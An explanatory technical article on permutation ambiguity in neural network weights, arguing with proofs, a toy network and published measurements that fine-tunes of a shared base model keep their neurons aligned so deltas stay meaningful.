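# Why a shared base model removes permutation ambiguity from fine-tune deltas

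## Permutation ambiguity and fine-tune deltas

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. The weights determine what the network computes, but many different lists of weights compute exactly the same thing. The best-known reason is permutation ambiguity. The units inside a network have no natural order, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match changes the list of weights without changing the network's behavior.

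Permutation ambiguity matters to people who treat weights as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that has grown up around large public collections of trained models. The field's typical tool is a weight reader, a model or statistic that takes another network's weights as input and predicts something about that network, such as its accuracy. If the units in the weight files are shuffled, a weight reader has to work without information about which unit is which. This problem appears to be mostly absent when the networks descend from one common ancestor by further training.

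### Weights, neurons and deltas

The smallest useful example is a network with one hidden layer. It multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple function σ (the activation) to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix W₂:

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

Each number between the two multiplications belongs to one hidden neuron, or hidden unit. Neuron i's incoming weights are row i of W₁, and its outgoing weights are column i of W₂. σ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Real networks usually add a constant, the bias, to each neuron and stack many layers. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain a block of this shape in every layer. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each of the twelve blocks has 3,072 neurons, going by the layer widths in Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*.

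Training a large network from random starting weights is expensive, so most people start from a network that somebody else has trained, called the base model. A fine-tune is the network produced by training the base model further, usually briefly and on narrower data. The delta is the fine-tune's weights minus the base's, entry by entry, so it shows what the extra training changed. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis on combining networks by arithmetic on their weights, calls this difference a "task vector".

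Some fine-tunes are distributed as deltas. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter stores the delta of a weight matrix as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the same size as the weight matrix. For a 3,072 by 768 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 30,720 numbers, while the full delta would hold 2,359,296. Many pairs of B and A give the same product, but the product is an ordinary delta.

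### Reordering the neurons

Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by P changes the order of its entries and nothing else, and multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ restores the old order. Permutation symmetry is the fact that the replacement

W₁ → P W₁,  W₂ → W₂ Pᵀ

leaves the network's function as it was. The proof takes one line:

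W₂ Pᵀ σ(P W₁ x) = W₂ Pᵀ P σ(W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

P can be moved out of σ because the activation is elementwise. It applies the same function to each coordinate separately, so permuting the coordinates before or after applying it gives the same result. If each position had its own activation function, moving a neuron would change what it computes, and the argument would fail. Biases don't affect the argument because they move with their neurons. In a deeper network, every hidden layer has its own P, so a matrix between two hidden layers has its rows reordered by one permutation and its columns by another.

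The observation goes back to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of h neurons has h! equivalent orderings, because there are h candidates for the first position, h − 1 for the second, and so on down to one. Three neurons have 6 orderings, ten have 3,628,800, and a single GPT-2 Small layer of 3,072 neurons has about 10⁹³⁸¹. The counts for separate layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

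The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings reachable from it in this way. Other changes to the weights also preserve the function, such as rescaling a neuron's incoming weights and reversing the scaling in its outgoing weights, and these make the orbit larger.

### A toy network

The table shows a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Each cell gives a neuron's two incoming weights in brackets and its outgoing weight after the arrow. The middle column is a small fine-tune of the base, and the right-hand column is the same fine-tune with neurons 1 and 2 swapped.

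| Position | Base | Fine-tune | Fine-tune, 1 and 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, −0.50) → 0.60 | (1.02, −0.50) → 0.60 | (0.30, 0.85) → −1.05 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.80) → −1.10 | (0.30, 0.85) → −1.05 | (1.02, −0.50) → 0.60 |
| 3 | (−0.70, 0.40) → 0.90 | (−0.70, 0.39) → 0.90 | (−0.70, 0.39) → 0.90 |

For the input (1, 2), the base gives −2.000 and both versions of the fine-tune give −2.016. The two versions also agree on every other input. Subtracting the base from each version gives its delta.

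| Position | Delta of the fine-tune | Delta of the swapped fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.02, 0.00) → 0.00 | (−0.70, 1.35) → −1.65 |
| 2 | (0.00, 0.05) → 0.05 | (0.72, −1.30) → 1.70 |
| 3 | (0.00, −0.01) → 0.00 | (0.00, −0.01) → 0.00 |

The delta of the unswapped fine-tune shows that training mostly changed neuron 2, which now responds slightly more to the second input and lowers the output slightly less per unit of activity. The delta of the swapped version suggests large changes to neurons 1 and 2 that training didn't make. Its length (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is 3.18, compared with 0.07 for the unswapped delta, and is even larger than the length of the base's own weights, 2.24.

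The algebra shows where the extra bulk comes from. If the fine-tune's first matrix is W₁ + Δ, the swapped file holds P(W₁ + Δ), and subtracting the base leaves

P(W₁ + Δ) − W₁ = PΔ + (P − I)W₁

where I is the identity matrix. The real delta is still there, reordered, as PΔ. But (P − I)W₁ sits on top of it, and that term consists of differences between unrelated neurons of the base. It carries no information about the fine-tuning, and it is as large as the weights themselves.

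### The burden on learning from independent networks

In the toy case, two neurons were swapped in a network with a known order, but networks trained from different random weights never shared a neuron order. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the random seed alone determines which of the equivalent weight settings a training run reaches. The weight in row 1, column 1 of one file therefore has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in another.

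Averaging the toy base with the swapped fine-tune turns neurons 1 and 2 into near-copies of each other, with incoming weights of about (0.65, 0.18) and (0.66, 0.15). For the input (1, 2), the averaged network outputs −0.38, while the two original networks both gave about −2. A weight reader that learns from examples has a related problem: what it learns about position 1 in one network is of little use in the next, so it must either see far more networks or get help with the ordering. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) groups the available help into three families: putting the networks into a common order, building a reader that ignores order, and showing the reader many orders.

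### Weight matching

Weight matching looks for the reordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights closest to another's. For networks with one hidden layer of h neurons, this is a linear assignment problem. The score for pairing neuron i of network A with neuron j of network B is the product of their incoming weights, summed over the inputs, plus the same sum for their outgoing weights. These scores form an h by h table, and the best matching takes one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching exactly, in time polynomial in h. For the toy base and the swapped fine-tune, pairing the neurons in the order listed scores −0.05, and the pairing that undoes the swap scores 5.01, the highest of the six possible pairings.

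Researchers still use this one-layer version. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches hidden layers of 256 and 1,024 neurons this way before comparing networks trained from different seeds. It matches neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, concatenated into one vector per neuron.

Deeper networks are harder to match because the order of each hidden layer depends on the order of its neighbors. Comparing the incoming weights of neurons in the second hidden layer requires knowing the order of the first, which in turn depends on the second through its outgoing weights. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best match for the whole network at once is NP-hard when there are two or more hidden layers. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a constant factor of the best score. Their algorithm instead holds every layer but one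 fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer, moves to another, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best match.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al.) made the method well known by using it to reach a loss barrier of zero between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The loss barrier is the usual test of matching. It is measured by mixing two networks' weights in varying proportions and finding how far the worst mixture's error rises above the average error of the two originals.

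That success has not carried over to large transformers, at least for plain weight matching. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured a barrier of 6.28 between independently trained 160-million-parameter language models from the Pythia family, and 6.04 after weight matching. At 410 million parameters, matching raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65. Their own method lowered the smaller pair's barrier to 0.18, but it needs text to train on, and it tunes continuous rewrites of the weights, such as rotations, while keeping the neuron order from weight matching.

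NP-hardness is probably not the main reason neurons are hard to match between independently trained networks. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, report that most existing methods can recover a known shuffle of a single network, while neuron correspondences between independently trained networks that encode 3D scenes are noisy and ambiguous. Every neuron has an exact counterpart in a shuffled copy, but separate training runs may not produce the same neurons.

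### Readers that ignore order, and permuted copies

A reader can avoid the matching problem if its structure makes neuron order irrelevant. The simplest way is to apply the same formula to each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and add up the results, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) worked out every linear layer that respects permutation symmetry and built readers from them. These layers use sums over neurons, copies of those sums passed back to each neuron, and ordinary dense layers where the order is fixed, as it is for inputs and outputs. Most neural networks that read weights now take permutation symmetry into account by design, according to *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026). Designing them this way takes some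 engineering. The 2023 layers fit one network shape at a time, and Kozyra and Bronstein have since written a compiler that works out from a model's code which parts of its weights must be permuted together.

Training on randomly permuted copies requires less design work. *Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) introduced this method, which shuffles the neurons of each network in the training set without changing the network's function, then trains the reader on the shuffled versions too, so that it learns to treat them alike. Making new copies takes almost no compute, since nobody has to train another network. In one of the paper's experiments, on networks with only 100 weights, adding permuted copies raised a model's score for compressing and reconstructing weights from 49.2% to 72.9% (R², where 100% is perfect). But the number of orderings grows factorially, so a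 reader can be trained on all six orderings of the toy network but only a tiny fraction of those of a layer with thousands of neurons.

Navon and colleagues compared all three remedies on one task. For each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a small network from its own random seed to reproduce the image. They then measured how often readers identified the digit from the weights alone. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. An ordinary reader was right 17.55% of the time, and training it on permuted copies as well raised that to 29.26%. Matching the weights beforehand gave 58.98%, and the order-ignoring reader reached 85.71%. Kozyra and Bronstein have since reached 98.18% on the same benchmark with another order-ignoring reader.

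Even so, neuron order is only part of the difficulty with independently trained networks. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) found in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* that readers that ignore neuron order still overfit badly when the training set had only one trained network per object, and did better when it had several. Two networks trained separately to represent the same image differ in more than neuron order, and a reader has to learn to ignore those other differences too.

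People who work with fine-tunes of a common base mostly skip these remedies. They subtract the base and add, average or inspect the resulting deltas directly. Li and Shen call merging independently trained models significantly harder than this kind of delta arithmetic, and Crisostomi attributes the ease of merging fine-tunes partly to pre-training, which has already fixed the arrangement of the neurons. Yet a fine-tune has just as many equivalent orderings as any other network of its shape, and the toy example shows that a little reshuffling can ruin a delta. Why do fine-tunes of one base seem not to need the remedies?

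## Why fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place

The usual explanation is that a fine-tune inherits its neuron order from the base. Song and Zheng (2026) state without proof in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning implicitly preserves the correspondence between hidden units that pre-training established. A shared starting point doesn't guarantee this by itself. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, so two neurons could in principle swap places.

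The full argument has three premises. First, training works the same way whatever order the neurons are in, so it can't impose a particular order. Second, fine-tuning changes each neuron too little to make it look like a different one. Third, the gradient has no component along continuous changes to the weights that preserve the network's function, such as rescaling, so training doesn't directly push the weights in those directions. The first two premises hold well for ordinary fine-tuning, but the third is only an approximation.

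### Training has no preferred order

Let θ stand for all of a network's weights and L(θ) for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let Pθ be the same weights after a reordering of the hidden neurons. Reordering leaves the function as it was, so L(Pθ) = L(θ). The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. Differentiating both sides with the chain rule gives Pᵀ∇L(Pθ) = ∇L(θ), and multiplying by P gives

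∇L(Pθ) = P∇L(θ)

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η, taken from the reordered weights, therefore ends at

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

This is the point that the same step reaches from θ, with the neurons reordered. The next step starts from there, so the same argument applies to every step of training. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and calls a training procedure equivariant if permuting the starting weights permutes the final weights in the same way and changes nothing else.

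The toy network from the previous section shows why fine-tuning keeps every neuron in its place. For the input (2, 1), the base outputs −0.64. Suppose the target is −0.74 and the loss is half the squared error. The table shows each neuron's gradient and its weights after one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Neuron | Base | Gradient | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, −0.50) → 0.60 | (0.12, 0.06) → 0.15 | (0.988, −0.506) → 0.585 |
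| 2 | (0.30, 0.80) → −1.10 | (−0.22, −0.11) → 0.14 | (0.322, 0.811) → −1.114 |
| 3 | (−0.70, 0.40) → 0.90 | (0, 0) → 0 | (−0.70, 0.40) → 0.90 |

Each neuron's gradient depends on its own weights, the input and the network's overall error, but not on its position number. So swapping neurons 1 and 2 before the step just swaps the first two rows of the table.

Practical training differs from plain gradient descent in several ways, most of which don't invalidate the proof. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, and the proof still holds if both runs use the same batches. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. It does this for each weight separately, so it commutes with reordering for the same reason that an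 elementwise activation does. Piven and colleagues list the conditions: the running averages start at zero, interchangeable weights share the same settings, and the stopping rule doesn't depend on neuron order. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a common factor at each step, also commutes with reordering.

The result also covers the gated layers of current language models. In these layers, each neuron has two incoming rows, one in a "gate" matrix and one in an "up" matrix, and the layer multiplies the two resulting numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient is equivariant when a permutation moves both rows along with the neuron's outgoing column.

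Equivariance fails when the training procedure depends on a neuron's position. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learning rate that depends on the neuron's index. A more realistic case is dropout, which turns off some neurons at each training step. If the list of dropped positions is fixed in advance, moving a neuron changes when it is turned off, so only reorderings that leave the list unchanged remain symmetries. If training draws the list at random, equivariance holds only for the distribution of results, so reordering the neurons at the start reorders that distribution in the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that language model training typically no longer uses dropout.

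With LoRA, the symmetry also holds only on average over the random initialization. The standard method initializes B to zero and A to random values. In an adapter for the outgoing matrix W₂, each column of A corresponds to one neuron, so any particular random A ties its values to specific neuron positions.

These failures of equivariance don't necessarily make neurons change places. A position-dependent learning rate makes some neurons learn faster than others, but it doesn't move neuron 5 into neuron 6's slot. Equivariance also doesn't guarantee that neurons stay in place. For example, a training procedure that ends by swapping the two neurons with the largest weights is equivariant, because it picks them by weight rather than position, but the swap ruins the delta. Equivariance only means that training doesn't favor a particular order of neurons. Showing that neurons don't trade places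 requires a separate argument about how far they move.

### One start or many

The same theorem explains why independently trained networks end up with their neurons in different orders. Random initialization normally draws the weights of every neuron in a layer from the same distribution, so any reordering of an initial network is as likely as the original. Zhu and colleagues define this symmetry of the initial distribution separately from the equivariance of training, and Piven and colleagues prove that the two together make the distribution of trained networks symmetric as well. Across random seeds, a trained network is therefore equally likely to have any of its h! neuron orders.

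Zhu and colleagues build a statistical test on this fact. If two models were randomly initialized independently of each other, shuffling one model's neurons shouldn't systematically change how similar its weights are to the other's. If the weights match much better in the original order than in shuffled orders, the models are probably related.

Every fine-tune of a shared base starts from the same weights in the same order. Those weights were randomly initialized only once, before the base was trained, so the symmetry of the initial distribution no longer matters. A fine-tune would be equally likely to end with its neurons in any order only if someone randomly shuffled the base's neurons before each training run.

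### How far a neuron can move

The vector wᵢ contains base neuron i's incoming weights, or its incoming and outgoing weights concatenated. After fine-tuning, it becomes vᵢ = wᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the neuron's part of the delta. Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021) point out in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings* that maximizing the matching score from the previous section is the same as minimizing the total squared distance between paired v's and w's, because each vector's squared length enters the total once whatever the pairing.

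Let sᵢ be the distance from wᵢ to the nearest other neuron in the base, and suppose that every neuron moves by less than half of its own sᵢ. Then for any other neuron j, the triangle inequality gives

|vᵢ − wⱼ| ≥ |wᵢ − wⱼ| − |δᵢ| > sᵢ − sᵢ/2 = sᵢ/2 > |δᵢ| = |vᵢ − wᵢ|

So each fine-tuned neuron is closer to its own former position than to that of any other neuron. Keeping the original order minimizes every term of the total, and any other pairing makes at least two terms larger, so the identity is the unique best matching.

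The toy network meets this condition easily. With incoming and outgoing weights combined, neurons 1 and 3 are 1.95 apart, and neuron 2 is 2.25 from neuron 1 and 2.27 from neuron 3. Neurons 1 and 3 can therefore each move by up to 0.97, and neuron 2 by up to 1.13. In the fine-tune from the previous section, neuron 1 moved by 0.02, neuron 3 by 0.01, and neuron 2 by 0.07, which is about a sixteenth of its limit.

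For larger networks, a reference case is a layer whose neurons all have the same length r and are at right angles to one another. Any two are √2·r apart, so the limit on how far each can move is half that distance, r/√2, or about 0.71 times its own length. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports average relative changes of 0.006 to 0.156 between eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions. These are averages over whole matrices, so individual neurons could still exceed the limit.

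Real neurons are not exactly at right angles, but random vectors with many entries come close. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution of the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions. (The cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For large d it is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, so the chance of a cosine above t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). Comparing one vector with h others should then produce about h·e^(−dt²/2) cosines above t. That number falls to one at

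t = √(2 ln h / d)

which is therefore about the largest cosine to expect by chance. For the incoming rows of a GPT-2 Small layer, with 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, it comes to 0.14. The closest pair in the whole layer has more chances to be close: Cai and colleagues' limit for all pairs is √(4 ln h / d), or about 0.20. Even that pair would leave each of its members free to move by 0.63 times its length. The figure of 0.71 is slightly too generous for a random layer of this size, but not by much.

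### Why high dimension leaves more room

The half-distance condition covers the worst case, in which two neurons move straight toward each other. Expanding the squared distances shows that swapping neurons i and j gives a closer match than leaving them in place exactly when their combined movement toward each other, measured along the line between them, exceeds the distance between them. Movement perpendicular to that line has no effect on the comparison. If every neuron in the layer moves by the same vector, the best matching stays the same, however long that vector is.

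A change in a random direction in high dimension is almost entirely sideways. Suppose fine-tuning adds a random change ρ times as long as the row itself. The new row has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + ρ²) with its old self, because the change is nearly at right angles to the old row. Its cosines with the other rows are just chance values, peaking near √(2 ln h / d). The old row still wins as long as

1 + ρ² < d / (2 ln h)

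For the GPT-2 Small layer, the right-hand side is about 48, so ρ can be nearly seven. A row could change randomly by several times its own length and still be recognizable. At ρ = 5, for example, its cosine with the old row is 0.20, still above the 0.14 that chance would produce.

Kunisky and Niles-Weed proved a precise version of this estimate. In their model, n random points with normally distributed coordinates each receive normally distributed noise, and the noisy copies are shuffled. The points correspond to neurons, and the ratio of the noise variance to the points' variance corresponds to ρ². When d is large compared with ln n, weight matching makes no mistakes, with high probability, if this ratio is below d/(4 ln n) by any fixed proportion. For the GPT-2 Small layer, this would allow a ρ of up to about 4.9. The limit is stricter than in the estimate above because all 3,072 rows have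 to match correctly at once.

Matching still gets all but a vanishing fraction of the points right up to a variance of d/(2 ln n), or a ρ of nearly seven. Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* that above this threshold, no method can recover any fixed fraction of the pairs. These theorems describe limits as n grows, so the figures for a single layer are rough guides.

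The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* (Schwengber and Oliveira, 2024) gives conditions for error-free matching when the points and the noise have independent coordinates from almost any distribution whose extreme values are about as rare as a normal distribution's. The amount of noise that matching can tolerate depends on the number of dimensions. For points with few coordinates, Kunisky and Niles-Weed found that error-free matching needs a noise variance well below n^(−4/d). If the 3,072 neurons had only two weights each, the random change would have to be far smaller than 1/3,072 of the typical weight, because thousands of points would be crowded into a plane.

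A bigger concern is that fine-tuning is not random noise. The gradient for a neuron's incoming row is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and earlier training on similar inputs shaped the base's rows. A neuron's change may therefore point partly toward its neighbors, and changes to different neurons may be correlated. For this reason, the tolerance of several row lengths mainly shows how much space there is in high dimensions. The half-distance condition doesn't assume that changes are random or uncorrelated, and it already allows changes larger than most fine-tuning makes. It fails for near-duplicate neurons, which have almost no space between them, but mixing up two of those adds only their small difference to the delta.

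### Rescaling and rotation

Permutations are discrete, so for two neurons to trade places, their weights have to cross the whole gap between them. Other changes that preserve a network's function are continuous, and training could make them gradually. One is rescaling a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights so that the effects cancel. Another, in many transformers, is rotating the coordinates that all the layers share and adjusting every matrix to match. Even a small change of this kind would add differences to the delta that don't affect what the network does.

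Fine-tuning should move the weights very little along the orbit. The orbit consists of equivalent weight settings, so the loss is the same everywhere on it, and the gradient is at right angles to it at every point. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, a paper on detecting reused model weights, draw a stronger conclusion for rotations and similar length-preserving rewrites. They describe the weights near a given point by two sets of coordinates, one for the position along the orbit and one for everything else. Since the gradient along the orbit is zero, they argue, the position along the orbit stays constant throughout training, given infinite numerical precision and an optimizer that respects the symmetry.

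This doesn't strictly follow. Every step can be at right angles to the orbit while the steps together still produce movement along it. Take two weight vectors of length 1 in a plane, and suppose that the network's function depends on their lengths and the angle between them, but not on a rotation of both together. A small movement is at right angles to that joint rotation if the two turns, each multiplied by the squared length of its vector, add up to zero. The following sequence obeys this rule throughout:

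1. Turn the first vector by 10° and the second by −10°.
2. Stretch the second vector to length 2.
3. Turn the first vector by −16° and the second by 4°.
4. Shrink the second vector back to length 1.

Both lengths and the angle between the vectors are back where they started, but each vector has turned by −6°. The pair has moved along its orbit even though no step pointed in that direction. A falling cat similarly turns over without any angular momentum. So in general, keeping every training step at right angles to the orbit doesn't guarantee that any coordinate along it stays fixed.

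Gradient descent in very small steps on one fixed loss function could not complete this loop, since the loss would have to return to its starting value. But training on batches changes the loss function at every step, so two fine-tunes that reach equivalent weights by different routes can end up rotated relative to each other. The rotation should be small for a light fine-tune, because it comes from the product of two changes (here a turn and a stretch). If the weights change by a few percent, the rotation is on the order of a tenth of a percent.

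Under Zhang and Goldstein's condition, the optimizer respects rotations, so rotating the start rotates the result in the same way. As with permutations, this equivariance doesn't guarantee that the result stays in place relative to its own start.

### A conserved quantity for ReLU neurons

For rescaling, the stronger claim does hold in an idealized form. Let w be a ReLU neuron's incoming weights, including any bias, and let a be its outgoing weights. The loss is the same at (cw, a/c) for every positive c. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero at c = 1 gives

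w·∇_w L − a·∇_a L = 0

Now let the weights follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The squared length of w changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L, and the squared length of a at the rate −2a·∇_a L. These two rates are equal, so the difference

Q = |w|² − |a|²

never changes. Rescaling by c turns Q into c²|w|² − |a|²/c², which always rises as c rises, so each value of Q picks out exactly one scale. Gradient flow therefore can't slide a neuron freely along its rescaling orbit. In the gated layers of newer language models, the same derivation applies to the neuron's row in the up matrix and its outgoing column.

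Q is only approximately conserved in practice because real steps have a finite size. Neuron 1 of the toy base has Q = 1.25 − 0.36 = 0.89. In the gradient step shown earlier, the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights each fell by about 0.018, while Q fell by only 0.000045. One step of plain gradient descent changes Q by η²(|∇_w L|² − |∇_a L|²). Halving the learning rate cuts this change to about a quarter, so with twice as many steps the total drift is about half as large.

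Weight decay breaks the conservation law more directly, because its penalty on large weights changes along the rescaling orbit. If each step multiplies all the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, it multiplies Q by (1 − ηλ)². Over time this pulls each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors toward equal length. The pull is weak in a short run. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, Q would shrink by about 0.2% over 1,000 steps. Weight decay causes no such pull along rotations, because shrinking a vector is always at right angles to turning it.

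Adam affects both kinds of rewrite. It scales each entry of the gradient separately, so its update is generally no longer perpendicular to the orbit. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate, up or down depending on the gradient's sign. With a learning rate of 0.01, neuron 1 of the toy base would move to (0.99, −0.51) → 0.59, and Q would rise from 0.89 to 0.8921. This drift in Q is nearly fifty times that of the plain gradient step, although the two steps are about equally long.

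Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that Adam doesn't fit their idealization, but they think training probably still follows the gradient closely enough. They report that their detection method works very well even on models trained on trillions of additional tokens with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. This is good evidence that related models stay recognizably aligned, but it doesn't show that drift along the orbit is zero.

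The size of the delta limits the drift, whatever the optimizer. Of all the equivalent versions of a fine-tune, the one closest to the base is at least as close to it as the fine-tune itself, so by the triangle inequality that version is at most two delta lengths from the fine-tune. If fine-tuning moved the weights by 2% of their length, undoing all of the drift would change them by at most 4%. In a layer with ordinary spacing between neurons, such a drift would be too small to make one neuron look like another. But it could still be a sizable part of the delta, and subtracting the base would not separate it from the changes that affect the model's behavior.

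## How closely real fine-tunes stay aligned with their base

Anyone can check the limits in the previous section against published models, because comparing two weight files doesn't require access to the training run. Wang measured how far the weights moved from the base to the developer's own instruct version, a fine-tune that follows instructions, in eight language models. Zhu and colleagues tested whether each neuron in one model best matches the neuron at the same position in another. Both found strong alignment in ordinary fine-tunes. The harder case is a base model whose developer has trained it on trillions more tokens (words or pieces of words).

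### Eight base and instruct pairs

Wang compares models one transformer block at a time. A block contains a layer of hidden neurons, an attention part that passes information between positions in the text, and a few short vectors of normalization weights. For a weight matrix W in the base and its counterpart V in the instruct version, the two measures are

cosine = ⟨W, V⟩ / (|W| |V|)

relative change = |V − W| / |W|

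Here ⟨W, V⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |W| is the length of W. Wang averages each measure over all the weight matrices and vectors in a block. Both measures compare the files entry by entry, so they depend on neuron order. If W and V have the same length, the relative change equals √(2(1 − cosine)), so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative change of 0.14.

| Base and instruct pair | Blocks | Cosine across blocks | Mean relative change |
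|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | above 0.999 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | above 0.999 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | above 0.999 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | above 0.999 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.156 |

The changes are small, but they affect almost every part of the network. Of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B, only two short bias vectors were identical in the base and instruct versions, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B were. Wang also tried to compress the deltas of three Qwen2.5 models into pairs of thin matrices, like those of a LoRA adapter. In 87 of the 88 blocks, keeping the error within 5% took more storage than the full block.

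All of these means are far below the half-distance limit of about 0.71, but instruct versions don't always stay this close to their base. For Gemma-1-2B, Wang measured a mean relative change of 0.610, about twelve times that of its successor. Mistral's relative change fell from 0.140 in version 0.1 to 0.006 in version 0.3, while Llama's was similar for Llama 2 (0.052) and Llama 3.1 (0.045). These releases differ in architecture, data, and training method, so the comparison can't show what caused the differences.

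Some of the paper's figures conflict. The relative change is below 0.13 in the abstract but reaches 0.156 in the main table. The means in an appendix, 0.016 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B, also differ from those in the table above, though they should be the same quantities. All the values are well below 0.71, so the conflicts don't affect the conclusion about neuron order.

### Shuffling the neurons as a control

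A cosine near 1 would not be evidence of alignment if all blocks with the same function scored that high. To check this, Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden neurons in one block of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base. The block's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but the average cosine between its neuron weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to about 0.002.

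The cosine also gives a rough limit on how many neurons could be out of place. If all the rows of a matrix have the same length, the cosine for the whole matrix is the average of the cosines for its rows. A neuron that has traded places with an unrelated one contributes about zero to that average. A cosine that rounds to 1.000 is at least 0.9995, so at most about four of 8,960 neurons could be displaced. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, the lowest block cosine is 0.990, so the limit is about 80. The real numbers are probably much lower, because these limits assume that every other neuron stayed exactly the same.

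Wang also checked individual matrices for outliers in three of the models. The largest relative change in any matrix was 0.029 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 0.018 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.192 for Llama-3.2-1B. But each matrix that holds neuron weights covers thousands of neurons, so a few neurons could change so much that they no longer resemble the originals without much effect on the matrix as a whole. Finding them would require comparing individual neurons.

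Attention has a similar symmetry. Its matrices consist of parallel heads, and reordering whole heads consistently leaves the function unchanged. When Wang randomly reordered the heads in one block of each of three models, the average cosine of the attention matrices dropped from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15, so ordinary fine-tuning evidently keeps the heads in place too.

Rescaling changes the distance much more than the cosine. Wang multiplied the normalization weights in the same three blocks by random factors between 0.5 and 2, then divided the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors to cancel the effect. The cosine stayed between 0.94 and 0.97, while the distance between the blocks grew 7- to 23-fold. A fairly high cosine therefore doesn't rule out a lot of rescaling. The small relative changes in the table are better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does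 not rescale the weights this much.

### A test for shared neuron order

Zhu and colleagues start from a different problem: a raw distance between two models is hard to interpret. Earlier researchers had found that some related models are farther apart than some unrelated ones. The shuffling test introduced in the previous section gives each distance a standard of comparison. For models A and B, it works as follows:

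1. Measure the distance between the weights of A and B.
2. Make 99 copies of A with the hidden neurons, and the coordinates that all the layers share, in random order.
3. Measure the distance from each copy to B.
4. Find where the original A ranks among the 100 distances.

If A and B started from independent random weights, A is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance that it comes first is exactly 1%. This p-value requires no assumptions about B's training, but it does require A's training to satisfy the symmetry conditions described in the previous section.

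With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a test that needs no copies and tests neuron order directly. They match the neurons in a layer of A to those in the same layer of B by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, then calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired neurons. For unrelated models, the pairing is a random permutation, so the distribution of its rank correlation is known. They combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

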